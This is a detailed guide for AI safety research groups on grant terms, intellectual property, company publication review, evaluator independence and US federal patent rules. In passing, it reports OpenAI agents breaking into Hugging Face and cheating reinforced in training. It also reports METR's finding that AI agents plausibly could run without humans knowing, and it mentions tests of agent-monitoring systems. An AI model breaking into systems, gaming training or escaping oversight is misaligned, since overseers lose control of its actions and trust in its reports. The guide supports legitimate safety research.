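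Schmidt Sciences, the science funder of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is nearly as relaxed about ownership. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call on the safety of interacting AI agents, states that Schmidt Sciences "does not seek ownership of intellectual property arising from funded projects". Recipients keep the results unless a grant agreement provides otherwise. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it usually pays by gift, using a simple letter. A grant requires a signed agreement with intellectual property terms, so the gift is normally the better choice for an applicant offered both. Neither source's answers to applicants include a duty to release code or data.

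A company can join a Schmidt Sciences project but cannot lead one. The money normally goes to the lead university or nonprofit, which pays its partners. Ownership follows the lead institution's policies, so a company that writes half the code may own none of it unless its contract with that institution gives it the rights. An independent researcher needs a fiscal sponsor to receive money from Schmidt Sciences or through SFF. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts and manages a grant for someone without charitable status, and some sponsors own everything the project produces.

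Coefficient Giving and EA Funds are hard to place on this scale because their calls for applications contain no terms on intellectual property. In its 2024 *Request for proposals* on AI governance, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was open to funding projects inside companies but expected such grants to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons". Only charities and certain other nonprofits could get money for general running costs. Coefficient has since begun investing in companies, so the remark may be out of date. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research made awards conditional on legal checks but also contained no terms on who would own the results. A funder can still put a release term in the grant agreement, so an applicant should ask for a copy early.

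EA Funds no longer takes applications for its Long-Term Future Fund, according to *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, though many older guides still recommend it. Starting in 2017, the fund made more than 820 small grants worth just under $35 million in total. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which began with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. The new fund lists its grants publicly by default but will leave one out if the work needs privacy. Its launch announcement includes no rule on releasing results.

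Foresight Institute went from preferring open source to requiring it within a few months. The June 2026 terms in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* included this selection criterion: "We prefer open source projects, unless there are specific reasons preventing it." A group with a good reason could keep something closed, though this might hurt its chances of funding. By autumn, the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* on local computing required grantees to open-source "the work product (code, data, and outputs) of the funding" and mentioned no exception.

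The autumn call also asked applicants for a business case for building and selling small computing clusters. This is compatible with open outputs, since a company can publish its designs and software and still earn money by assembling and supporting the machines. It works less well for a company that sells only software. But Foresight doesn't specify a licence, so unless the grant agreement restricts the choice, a software company could use a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code. Competitors who want to keep their changes private would then have a reason to pay for a separate licence.

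The strictest terms come with money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which co-funded the multi-agent call that closed in August 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* require recipients to license their work within three months of creating it. Code and inventions go under Apache 2.0, and other creative work goes under CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with credit. Recipients may not file patent applications on what the money produces, and they must place any rights those licences don't cover, including trade secrets, in the public domain.

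Several effects of these terms are easy to miss:

- The three months run from creation, so the first release may be due while the project still has a year and a half to go.
- Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence. If a group already owns a patent that its new code necessarily uses, it gives everyone who receives the code permission to use that patent in it, even though Google.org did not pay for the invention.
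- Data must be free and easy to find through major search engines, subject only to privacy law. A group therefore can't use this money to build a secret test set.
- The project must comply with Google's AI Principles, which Google can rewrite.

These conditions are the strictest in this group. They have no exception for dangerous results, so the money is unsuitable for building a program that generates attacks. They are also the easiest to avoid, because applicants could decline this funding on the application form and still be considered by the call's other funders.

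### What to settle before signing

The public call often only summarises the grant's terms. The main page for Foresight Institute's earlier *Secure AI Grant* programme had no open-source rule but referred applicants to a separate document of guidelines and conditions. An applicant should ask for the full agreement as soon as a funder shows serious interest, and look for the clauses below.

| Clause | What to check | What to ask for |
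|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Whether a sponsor or lead institution will own the results | A written transfer of rights, or a permanent licence, to the people doing the work |
| Results covered | Whether the release duty reaches work done before the grant or with other money | A list of the results covered, and a list of earlier work that is not |
| Licence | A named licence, or only "open source" | Freedom to choose, including copyleft |
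| Deadline | Whether it runs from creation, publication or the end of the grant | A date tied to the paper or the end of the project |
| Patents | A ban on filing, or a duty to publish before there is time to file | A short delay in publication while the group files |
| Data | Whether it includes test questions, personal records or logs of attacks | Named exemptions |
| Claims and repayment | Whether the group's liability has a limit | A limit equal to the grant |
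| Transfer | Whether the grant can move to a new organisation or a buyer | Consent that the funder cannot unreasonably refuse |

Applicants seeking exceptions to open-output terms can borrow grounds published by funders outside AI safety. The Moore Foundation's *Data Sharing and Intellectual Property Policy* normally leaves ownership with the grantee and calls for results to be free, or reasonably priced where justified. It allows delayed release to protect the legitimate interests of researchers and their subjects, and a more commercial approach where "exclusivity may actually lead to greater impact", for instance by attracting private investment or paying for upkeep.

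The Teagle Foundation's *Intellectual Property Policy* allows a different licence where income from sales is "critical to a grantee organization’s financial well-being", though Teagle expects such cases to be rare. The Lacuna Fund, which Google.org helped to start, pays for machine-learning datasets. Its *Intellectual Property Policy* (2020) used wording very close to Google.org's but gave the fund's advisory panels discretion in individual cases. Applicants to other funders with similar terms can reasonably ask for the same flexibility.

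A request for an exception works best when it is narrow. If a group says only "We may need to keep some material confidential", the funder can't tell how much it would be giving up and is more likely to refuse. The group could instead offer to publish the paper and the monitoring code, share 400 test questions only with named evaluators, and release those questions once it has replaced them. The funder can then see that it is getting most of what it wanted and when it will get the rest.

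Any exception to the open-output terms should be written into the signed agreement. Many contracts state that the written document is the whole agreement, so the group may not be able to rely on a programme officer's email after that officer leaves. The group should also keep dated records of which code existed before the grant began, since people are unlikely to remember two years later.

### What charitable money costs

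Charitable grants have other drawbacks besides open-output terms. Some funders don't fund companies, and most groups have to cover part of their running costs from other sources.

| Funder | Can a company receive the money? | Size of grant | Limit on overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes, as a grant or an investment | No fixed size | None published |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Only as a partner | Up to $1M, or $1M to over $5M | 10% of the award |
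| Open Philanthropy, AI governance | Yes, for specific projects | Usually $200,000 to $2M a year at first | None published |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Not stated | Usually under $150,000 | None published |
| Foresight Institute, autumn 2026 | Yes, if it can explain why it needs a grant | $30,000 to $100,000 | 10% of direct research costs |

Overheads, or indirect costs, are expenses such as rent, accounting, insurance and legal advice that don't arise from any single project. Schmidt Sciences allows at most $100,000 for them in a $1 million award, so a nonprofit with $200,000 in overheads for the project has to find the other $100,000 elsewhere. Foresight's limit is slightly tighter, because 10% of direct costs is about $9,100 of a $100,000 grant. Since legal advice is usually an overhead, a small group may be unable to pay anyone to review a funder's strict terms if the funder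 also sets a low limit. It helps to budget for specific work as a direct cost. Schmidt Sciences accepts staff salaries and software engineering as project costs, which can reasonably include an engineer's time preparing code for release.

The money also comes in short stretches. Schmidt Sciences funds projects for up to three years but pays one year at a time, and each later payment depends on progress. It will pay for several years upfront where the law requires an employer to have the money before hiring, but a small American nonprofit is unlikely to qualify. An SFF round takes six to eight months, and checks on a company can add up to three more, so a company that relies on one-year SFF grants may have to apply again almost as soon as it receives the last one. SFF's faster "speculation grants" usually arrive within a month of approval and can cover part of the gap.

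Charitable and commercial funders also want to hear opposite claims about the market. One question in the multi-agent call was whether a market failure made commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. An investor wants to hear that customers are ready to buy. A company can honestly make both claims about different parts of its work, but if it makes both about the same tool, it is misleading either the charitable funder or the investor.

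All this money comes from a few donors, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, also advises others. In 2024 it was passing applications to more than 20 other donors, who together gave over $50 million a year to the field, although they turned down most of what it recommended. Applicants who allowed sharing were substantially more likely to get funded. Evaluators also overlap. *Closing the LTFF* announced the end of the old EA fund, some of whose managers planned to keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. Foresight also offers to share applications with Lightcone Commons. Five applications may therefore get fewer than five independent opinions, although SFF is a partial exception because it brings in new evaluators each year.

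A group that depends on so few donors has less power to negotiate terms. If a dominant donor insists on a permissive licence, a nonprofit with four months of savings will probably sign. It may also hesitate to publish work that embarrasses the donor, even if the donor has never asked it to withhold anything.

Many of these donors have a financial interest in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. All three had made their fortunes elsewhere, and an early stake doesn't show that a donor has interfered with research. But a group that evaluates Anthropic's models should know about these investments and make sure its grant agreement gives the donor no power to delay or approve publication.

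Much more of the next wave of donors' money will come from AI shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions. The OpenAI Foundation already depends on its OpenAI shares. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, across all causes. Even the low figure is about twenty times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. EA Funds, which is using this forecast to raise money, argues that the field will soon be shorter of organisations than of money.

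Groups can't yet pay salaries from the forecast money. Pledges have no application form, and donors may choose other causes or wait years to sell their shares. The shares' value also depends on the success of companies that safety researchers may need to criticise, and a fall in AI share prices would affect many donors at once. Before using a three-year gift to hire staff, a nonprofit should find out whether the donor has promised dollars or shares, because shares can lose half their value before the second payment.

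## Taking money, computing or model access from AI companies

AI companies support outside safety research with cash, computing time and access to their models. Only the developer can let an outsider test an unreleased model or read its internal records, so charities cannot provide that access. In return, companies tend to ask for a licence to use the research and a chance to read it before publication, rather than ownership.

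| Form of support | Who normally owns the results | Who may delay or cut publication |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | The group | Nobody |
| Research grant | The group, often with a licence to the company | The company, if the agreement provides for review |
| Free computing or model access | The group, within the account's terms of use | The company, if the programme requires approval |
| Paid fellowship | Whoever the fellowship agreement names | The company, if the work uses its confidential information |
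| Contract to test a model | The group owns its tests and the company owns its model; the contract should settle who owns the report | The company, through confidentiality terms |
| Employment | The employer | The employer |

These are the usual positions, but the signed agreement overrides them. If a company offers a "gift" but asks in its letter for early access to papers or a licence to the code, the group should treat the letter as a grant agreement.

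### Thinking Machines' grant terms

Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (training them further on new data). The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, including research on safeguards that survive tampering. Applications closed on 25 September 2026. Recipients get up to six months of model access and support, with scheduled check-ins, according to the company's *Safety Research Grants*.

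Thinking Machines Lab claims no ownership of the papers, datasets or other materials that its grant recipients produce, according to its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026). But it takes a permanent licence to use them for any legal purpose, including training its own models, and can pass that licence on to others. The licence is non-exclusive, but it prevents recipients from selling anyone exclusive rights, and they would have to tell an investor that an AI company is already allowed to use their code for free.

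The terms encourage publication but do not require it. Anything the group publishes or discloses to third parties must carry the CC BY 4.0 licence or another open licence that the company approves. CC BY suits papers and data better than software, so a group releasing code should get approval for Apache 2.0 or MIT.

The strictest clause covers any work that uses Thinking Machines' materials or mentions the company. The group must send the company a copy and wait for written approval before publishing. Since the credits can only buy the company's own service, the clause probably covers nearly every paper from a grant. Even a line disclosing who paid for the computing would need approval. Thinking Machines may well approve everything quickly, but the terms set no deadline for an answer and no limit on the reasons for refusing, so the company could delay or block a result that embarrasses it.

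Together, the clauses make the grant a poor way to pay for secret tests, though it could suit experiments that the group always meant to publish. Suppose a group uses the credits to develop 400 secret test questions. If it shows them to an outside evaluator, it has disclosed them to a third party and must put them under an open licence. If it sends them to Thinking Machines, the company has no duty to keep them confidential and may train its models on them.

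Under the company's standard terms, any "feedback" on its services becomes its property, so a researcher who puts a new monitoring idea in a bug report might lose ownership of it. The group must also cover the company's legal costs from claims over the research, with no stated limit, while the company limits its own liability to $100. An organisation can ask for a separate agreement, which would override the standard terms where they conflict.

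### Free credits and limits on competing models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives smaller amounts to many more people. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants usually get $1,000 in credits for its publicly available models. The company reviews applications monthly. On the programme page, it claims neither ownership of the results nor a right to approve papers, so the ordinary terms of the researcher's account still apply.

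Researchers who receive credits from Anthropic get no exemption from its Usage Policy, so trying to break Claude's safeguards may trigger enforcement against their account, which could stop the project. Anthropic directs such researchers to its bug bounty programme, and those already working closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. Anthropic's separate credit programme for scientists also requires recipients to take part in surveys and interviews, and lets Anthropic publish anonymised findings from these.

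Anthropic and OpenAI have long barred customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Suppose a group has Claude label 50,000 agent transcripts and trains a small sabotage detector on the labels. The detector probably doesn't compete with Claude, but a general-purpose model trained on the same data might. The restriction would apply even if the group owned the labels, because the group accepted it as a condition of using the service. The group should get written permission before training, particularly if another funder requires it to release the dataset under a licence that lets anyone train on it.

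### Fellowships and jobs

Almeida (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* that Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week for four months and provides about $15,000 a month in computing. That is about $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing. Anthropic's researchers also supervise the fellows, who should finish with publishable work. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline* reports that OpenAI's fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and covers topics such as safety evaluation and robustness.

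The most important question for a fellow is whether the fellowship counts as employment. In the US, an employer automatically owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs. Fellows who are not employees generally keep their copyright unless they sign it over, so they should check the agreement for an assignment clause. A fellow who arrives with half-finished code should list it in the agreement. A fellow on leave from a nonprofit should also check that the nonprofit doesn't claim the same work.

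Employees of an AI company have much less room to negotiate. The company owns their code, normally acquires their inventions through their employment contracts, and decides what they publish. California law stops employers from claiming inventions that employees make entirely on their own time and with their own equipment, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business. A tool for monitoring AI agents would almost certainly relate to an AI developer's business, so an employee who plans to found a safety start-up should leave before writing its code.

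### Contracts to test a model

In a testing contract, the developer wants to keep its model weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions out of the developer's training data. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that protected both the weights and the questions. The model and questions were encrypted before entering a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even its operator can't read. The enclave ran only code that both sides had approved.

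MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the limits of this test. Some of Google's code was too complex to replace with open components, so AVERI had to accept code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Google's own services also helped verify that the enclave was genuine. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, while lawyers and code review cost more. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public never saw a safety score. Although the enclave kept the questions secret, the agreement still determined whether anyone could publish the answers.

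A company can also limit what an evaluator publishes by limiting what the evaluator investigates. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what had happened. The scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which may have been the most important part of the explanation. OpenAI reported that cheating had increased during a relevant training run and that the run had then reinforced it.

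### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic is the clearest example of what researchers can give up in exchange for access. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, models may improve faster than people can make them safe. Most of the data needed to measure the speedup are internal to the companies.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, took no payment for its 2026 study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary. METR held about fifteen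 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside Anthropic.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The main public evidence for the acceleration is Anthropic's combined index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

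Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The removed evidence includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable.

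According to METR, Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. This is a serious safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could help competitors speed up too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also argues that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that giving evaluators deep access is a way to be accountable without publishing everything. METR's own security incidents give some support to this caution. Its *Updates* disclose two notable ones in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

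METR accepted the terms and got data that no outsider could otherwise have used. It could state its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

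Before the study appeared, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, set out the problem with this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can check accounts against established standards, but AI evaluators are still working out theirs, and other researchers can't help if they see only the verdict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

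None of this required METR to give Anthropic its copyright. The restriction came from the conditions of access. An author who has agreed to withhold a figure isn't entitled to include it, even in a report they own.

Redaction can do less damage than this. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, said that the cuts to METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 removed details such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and that none affected the conclusions or the tone.

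Anthropic's announced terms for later work give it a narrower right to redact, at least on paper. In October it gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The November study's wider redaction right may date from August, when the work began. Even under the narrower terms, how much Anthropic could redact would depend on how broadly it could define a category such as model architecture.

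### Can a group stay independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organisations' employees are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

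Some organizations refuse money from AI companies but accept free use of their models. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of leading AI developers, and AVERI has a similar policy. AVERI uses models from six companies, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. METR can do without the companies' money because it raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in six months. A six-person group that turns down $50,000 from a company may be unable to replace it.

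METR depends on AI companies much more for access than for money, and refusing their money also does little to reduce that dependence. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. A team that works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices has trouble meeting the operational requirement.

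Firewalls can deal with personal conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such conflicts are likely to be common. More than 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows joined the company full-time, according to Learn Anthropic's *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's description. A group could bar staff from discussing jobs with a company while they are assessing it, but it can't prevent friendships between people in a small field.

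Pooled funds place an intermediary between the company and the researcher. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. Researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups could receive its grants. OpenAI also contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money does not influence which projects are funded. Brundage has suggested a rule for audits that "auditees can pay but not select".

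Pooled funding makes it harder for a company to punish a critic by cutting their grant. Contributors may still attach conditions, as Google.org did with its open-licence terms in the multi-agent call, and a pool doesn't oblige companies to give grant winners access to their models. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, which should make access harder to refuse, but the developers will commission the audits themselves.

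The easiest protection is to publish the terms of the agreement. METR opened its November report with a summary of Anthropic's redaction rights, so readers could judge from the start how much to discount the evidence. A small group can do the same by printing the clauses on review and payment at the front of every report. It should get permission before signing, because some contracts are confidential.

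METR's record is some evidence that evaluators can accept access from AI companies and still publish unfavorable findings. For its first Frontier Risk Report, four companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts on Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR still concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without humans knowing. In another review, published alongside the acceleration study, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. These examples can't show which investigations companies refused or which questions evaluators chose not to ask.

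### What to negotiate

A research group should first ask for a time limit on the company's review of its papers. Thirty days is a reasonable opening request, with the group free to publish if the company hasn't replied by then. A company may have a good reason to ask for longer if a paper describes a security hole that the company hasn't fixed. Researchers from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents as it stood on or before 21 July 2026, and METR published the results on 22 October. A group can accept a delay like that if the contract sets a final date that the company can't extend alone.

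The agreement should explicitly give the group the right to publish negative findings. The company can correct factual errors and remove information in listed categories, but it should not be able to change a conclusion or block publication because a result is unflattering. The group should be free to say that the company made redactions, whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material, and whether the group considers the redactions justified. It should also be free to report that the company withdrew data or narrowed the project partway through, as Anthropic did with the computing check.

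The group should attach to the contract a dated list of its background IP, meaning what it owned before the project or developed outside it. An evaluator's list might include its test questions, grading code and monitoring software. The company should get permission to use them only for the project, with no right to train models on them. The group should also limit any feedback clause to comments on the company's own products, so that it doesn't transfer rights to a research method by making a suggestion in a meeting.

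A safety group should not grant an AI company an exclusive licence, because the company could then keep a useful safeguard from every other developer. A non-exclusive licence is enough for the company to protect its own models. If the company wants a head start, the group could offer a few months' early access, with a fixed end date and no effect on publication. The contract should also not give the company a right to match other customers' offers or to approve new licences, because it could use either right to get exclusivity indirectly.

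A company is unlikely to negotiate all this over $1,000 in credits. A group that objects to a small programme's terms can buy the credits itself, and then it only has to check the account's ordinary terms.

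## Keeping patent rights under a US federal award

The Bayh-Dole Act lets a research group keep its patents under most US federal awards, but only if it reports and claims each invention on time. Until Congress passed the Act in 1980, the government generally kept the patents from research it paid for. It had built up about 28,000, and companies had licensed very few, according to *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Congress hoped more inventions would reach the public if the people who made them could profit.

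The Act is in sections 200 to 212 of title 35 of the US Code. Agencies apply it by putting a standard clause, 37 CFR 401.14, in their funding agreements. eCFR's *Standard patent rights clauses*, the government's online text of that clause, contains nearly all the duties and deadlines a research group needs to know.

### Which groups can keep their patents

The Bayh-Dole Act gives nonprofits and small businesses the right to keep patents on inventions they make under a federal award. Larger companies get the same right from presidential policy, now in Executive Order 12591, which a later president could change without Congress. A small business can have hundreds of employees, so nearly every safety start-up qualifies under the Act.

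OpenJurist's *35 USC 202* lists a few situations in which an agency can offer less favourable terms. One is when the recipient has no place of business in the United States, so a London group with an American grant can't assume it will own its patents. Another is "exceptional circumstances", where the agency decides that restricting ownership would better serve the Act's aims. The Department of Energy used this power in 2021 to impose stricter US manufacturing terms on its science and energy awards. Intelligence agencies can also restrict ownership to protect the security of their work, which could affect a group they pay to test models for hacking abilities.

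The Act covers grants, cooperative agreements and ordinary research contracts. It generally doesn't cover Other Transactions, whose patent terms the two sides negotiate.

### What counts as a subject invention

The government has rights only in a "subject invention", meaning one that the recipient conceived or "first actually reduced to practice" while doing the federally funded work. Reducing an invention to practice means making it work.

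Suppose a charity is paying a nonprofit's salaries in January, when the nonprofit comes up with an idea for a monitor that detects sabotage by reading an AI agent's internal activity. Early versions fail. In June the nonprofit starts a National Science Foundation grant on monitoring agents, and in August, during that project, the monitor detects planted sabotage for the first time. The monitor is now a subject invention, even though a charity paid for the idea. It would also be one if the federal grant had paid for the idea and the charity for the working version.

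If the monitor had already worked in May, it would be background IP and the government would have no patent rights in it. The nonprofit would need to prove this, so it should keep dated test results as well as dated notes.

A group can also use knowledge from a federal project in separate work without giving the government rights in the results. The regulations, in a copy on CustomsMobile, note that most inventions draw on knowledge from many earlier projects. They also allow a group to reuse equipment bought with federal money if other money covers the whole cost of the new work and the federal project doesn't suffer. The new work must fall outside what the group promised to do under the federal award. That is hard to show when the same researchers work on both projects in the same week, so each project should have its own written aims, budget and time records.

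### From invention to patent application

Before the work starts, the group must have its technical employees agree in writing to report inventions promptly and to assign them to the group. The clause doesn't require this of non-employees, so the group needs separate agreements with volunteers and visiting fellows. A subcontractor doing research keeps its own subject inventions, and the group can't demand them as a condition of the subcontract. A nonprofit that subcontracts the design of its monitor to a two-person company may therefore end up with no patent rights in the monitor.

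When an inventor reports an invention in writing to whoever handles the group's patents, the group has two months to disclose it to the funding agency. The disclosure must identify the award and the inventors, explain how the invention works, and mention any publication, sale, public use or submitted manuscript. Universities use a form for the inventor's report, but in a six-person nonprofit the report could be an email to the director. If the director is also the inventor, it may be unclear when the two months began. A dated one-page form would record the start date.

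Most agencies take disclosures through iEdison, a government website. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Funding Recipients Keep Most Federally Funded Inventions, but Some Cited Reporting Challenges* (2026) that some recipients have struggled to work out what to include. In March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs iEdison, published an optional sample form. One organisation representing small businesses told GAO that the reporting rules generally don't stop its members from bringing inventions to market.

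After disclosing an invention, the group has two years to tell the agency in writing whether it will keep title (ownership). GAO found that from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, small companies declined title to 8% of the inventions they disclosed, compared with 23% for nonprofits. One small company told GAO that it always keeps title because its business is patenting and licensing technology.

A group that chooses to keep title must file its first patent application within a year of making that choice. This can be a provisional application, which is cheap, needs little paperwork and secures an early filing date. The full application and any foreign applications are due ten months after the provisional one.

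Publication can shorten these deadlines. US patent law gives inventors one year after publishing to file, while Europe and many other places give them no grace period. AI safety researchers tend to post papers as soon as they finish them, so a group that wants foreign patents should file before the paper goes online. The following calendar shows how a hypothetical nonprofit might do this.

| Date | What happens | What the clause then requires |
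|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | A researcher conceives the monitor | Nothing until she reports it |
| 1 February 2027 | She reports it to the colleague who handles patents | Disclosure to the agency by 1 April 2027 |
| 15 March 2027 | The nonprofit discloses it | A decision on title by 15 March 2029 |
| 3 May 2027 | The nonprofit elects to keep title | A first application by 3 May 2028 |
| 17 May 2027 | It files a provisional application | Full and foreign applications by 17 March 2028 |
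| 24 May 2027 | It posts the paper | Nothing new for what the provisional application covers |
| 17 March 2028 | It files the full US application and the foreign ones | Reports on use, if the agency asks |

If the nonprofit had posted the paper on 24 May without filing a patent application, it would have lost its European rights that day but could still have filed in the US until 24 May 2028. If it had not yet decided whether to keep title, the agency could have moved the deadline for that decision to as early as 25 March 2028, 60 days before the end of the US filing period.

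An agency can extend the clause's deadlines, and it must object within 60 days to stop a one-year extension for the full application. But it can't extend the deadlines in patent law. A provisional application expires after twelve months, so the nonprofit's would expire on 17 May 2028 whatever the agency had agreed to. If the nonprofit filed its full application after that, it would lose the provisional's filing date, and if it filed on or after 25 May, its own paper would count as prior art.

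The patent application must state that the government supported the work and has rights in the invention. The agency can then ask for a report, up to once a year, on how development is going, when sales began and what royalties the group has received. If the group decides to stop paying for a patent, it must tell the agency at least 60 days before the legal deadline so that the agency can take over.

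### What the government keeps

The government gets a free, permanent, non-exclusive licence to use the invention anywhere in the world. The licence covers contractors working on the government's behalf, so an agency could hire a competitor to build the patented monitor for the agency's own systems without paying the inventors for the patent. For a start-up that expects to sell mainly to the Pentagon, this removes much of the patent's value. The competitor would still need the start-up's permission to sell the monitor to banks or AI developers.

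The agency that funded the work also has march-in rights. It can order the patent's owner or exclusive licensee to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse. It must first find one of four grounds:

- The owner hasn't taken effective steps to get the invention used, and isn't expected to do so within a reasonable time.
- The owner and its licensees aren't reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
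- They aren't meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
- An exclusive licensee has broken, or never made, the required promise to manufacture in the United States.

The health and safety ground could fit AI safety well. If one AI developer held an exclusive licence to a patented sabotage monitor, the agency could argue that other developers were running agents unmonitored, which left a safety need unmet. But march-in covers only the patent. The other developers would get permission to use the method but not the source code or data that made it work, so they would have to build their own versions.

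The manufacturing preference applies only when the owner gives someone an exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States, so a group that grants only non-exclusive licences can ignore it. The exclusive licensee must agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially in the country. The agency can waive this if the owner has tried and failed to find a licensee willing to do so, or if US manufacture isn't commercially feasible. The meaning of "manufactured" is much less clear for software than for batteries, for example when engineers in three countries write a program that a customer runs on rented servers. A group planning an exclusive licence for software should ask the agency in writing how the rule applies.

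### Extra duties for nonprofits

A nonprofit needs the agency's approval to transfer its US rights in a subject invention, unless the new owner is an organisation that manages inventions as one of its main functions. If two researchers leave to found a company around the monitor, the nonprofit can't give them the patent without that approval. It can license the patent to their company without approval, even exclusively, but tax law restricts exclusive licences from charities, and investors may prefer a company that owns its patents. A small business can sell its patent without approval, but the government keeps its rights in the patent after the sale.

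The nonprofit must also share royalties with the inventors and spend what is left after expenses on scientific research or education. Suppose the monitor brings in $100,000 in royalties, patent lawyers cost $20,000 and the inventors receive $25,000. The nonprofit can spend the other $55,000 on more safety research or a training course, but not on a lobbying campaign for AI regulation.

The nonprofit must make reasonable efforts to attract small businesses as licensees of the invention and, where appropriate, prefer them to larger ones. The agency can review these efforts and ask for changes. Large AI developers may be the only organisations that can use some safety methods, so the nonprofit should keep a record of the small companies it approached.

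### How groups lose title

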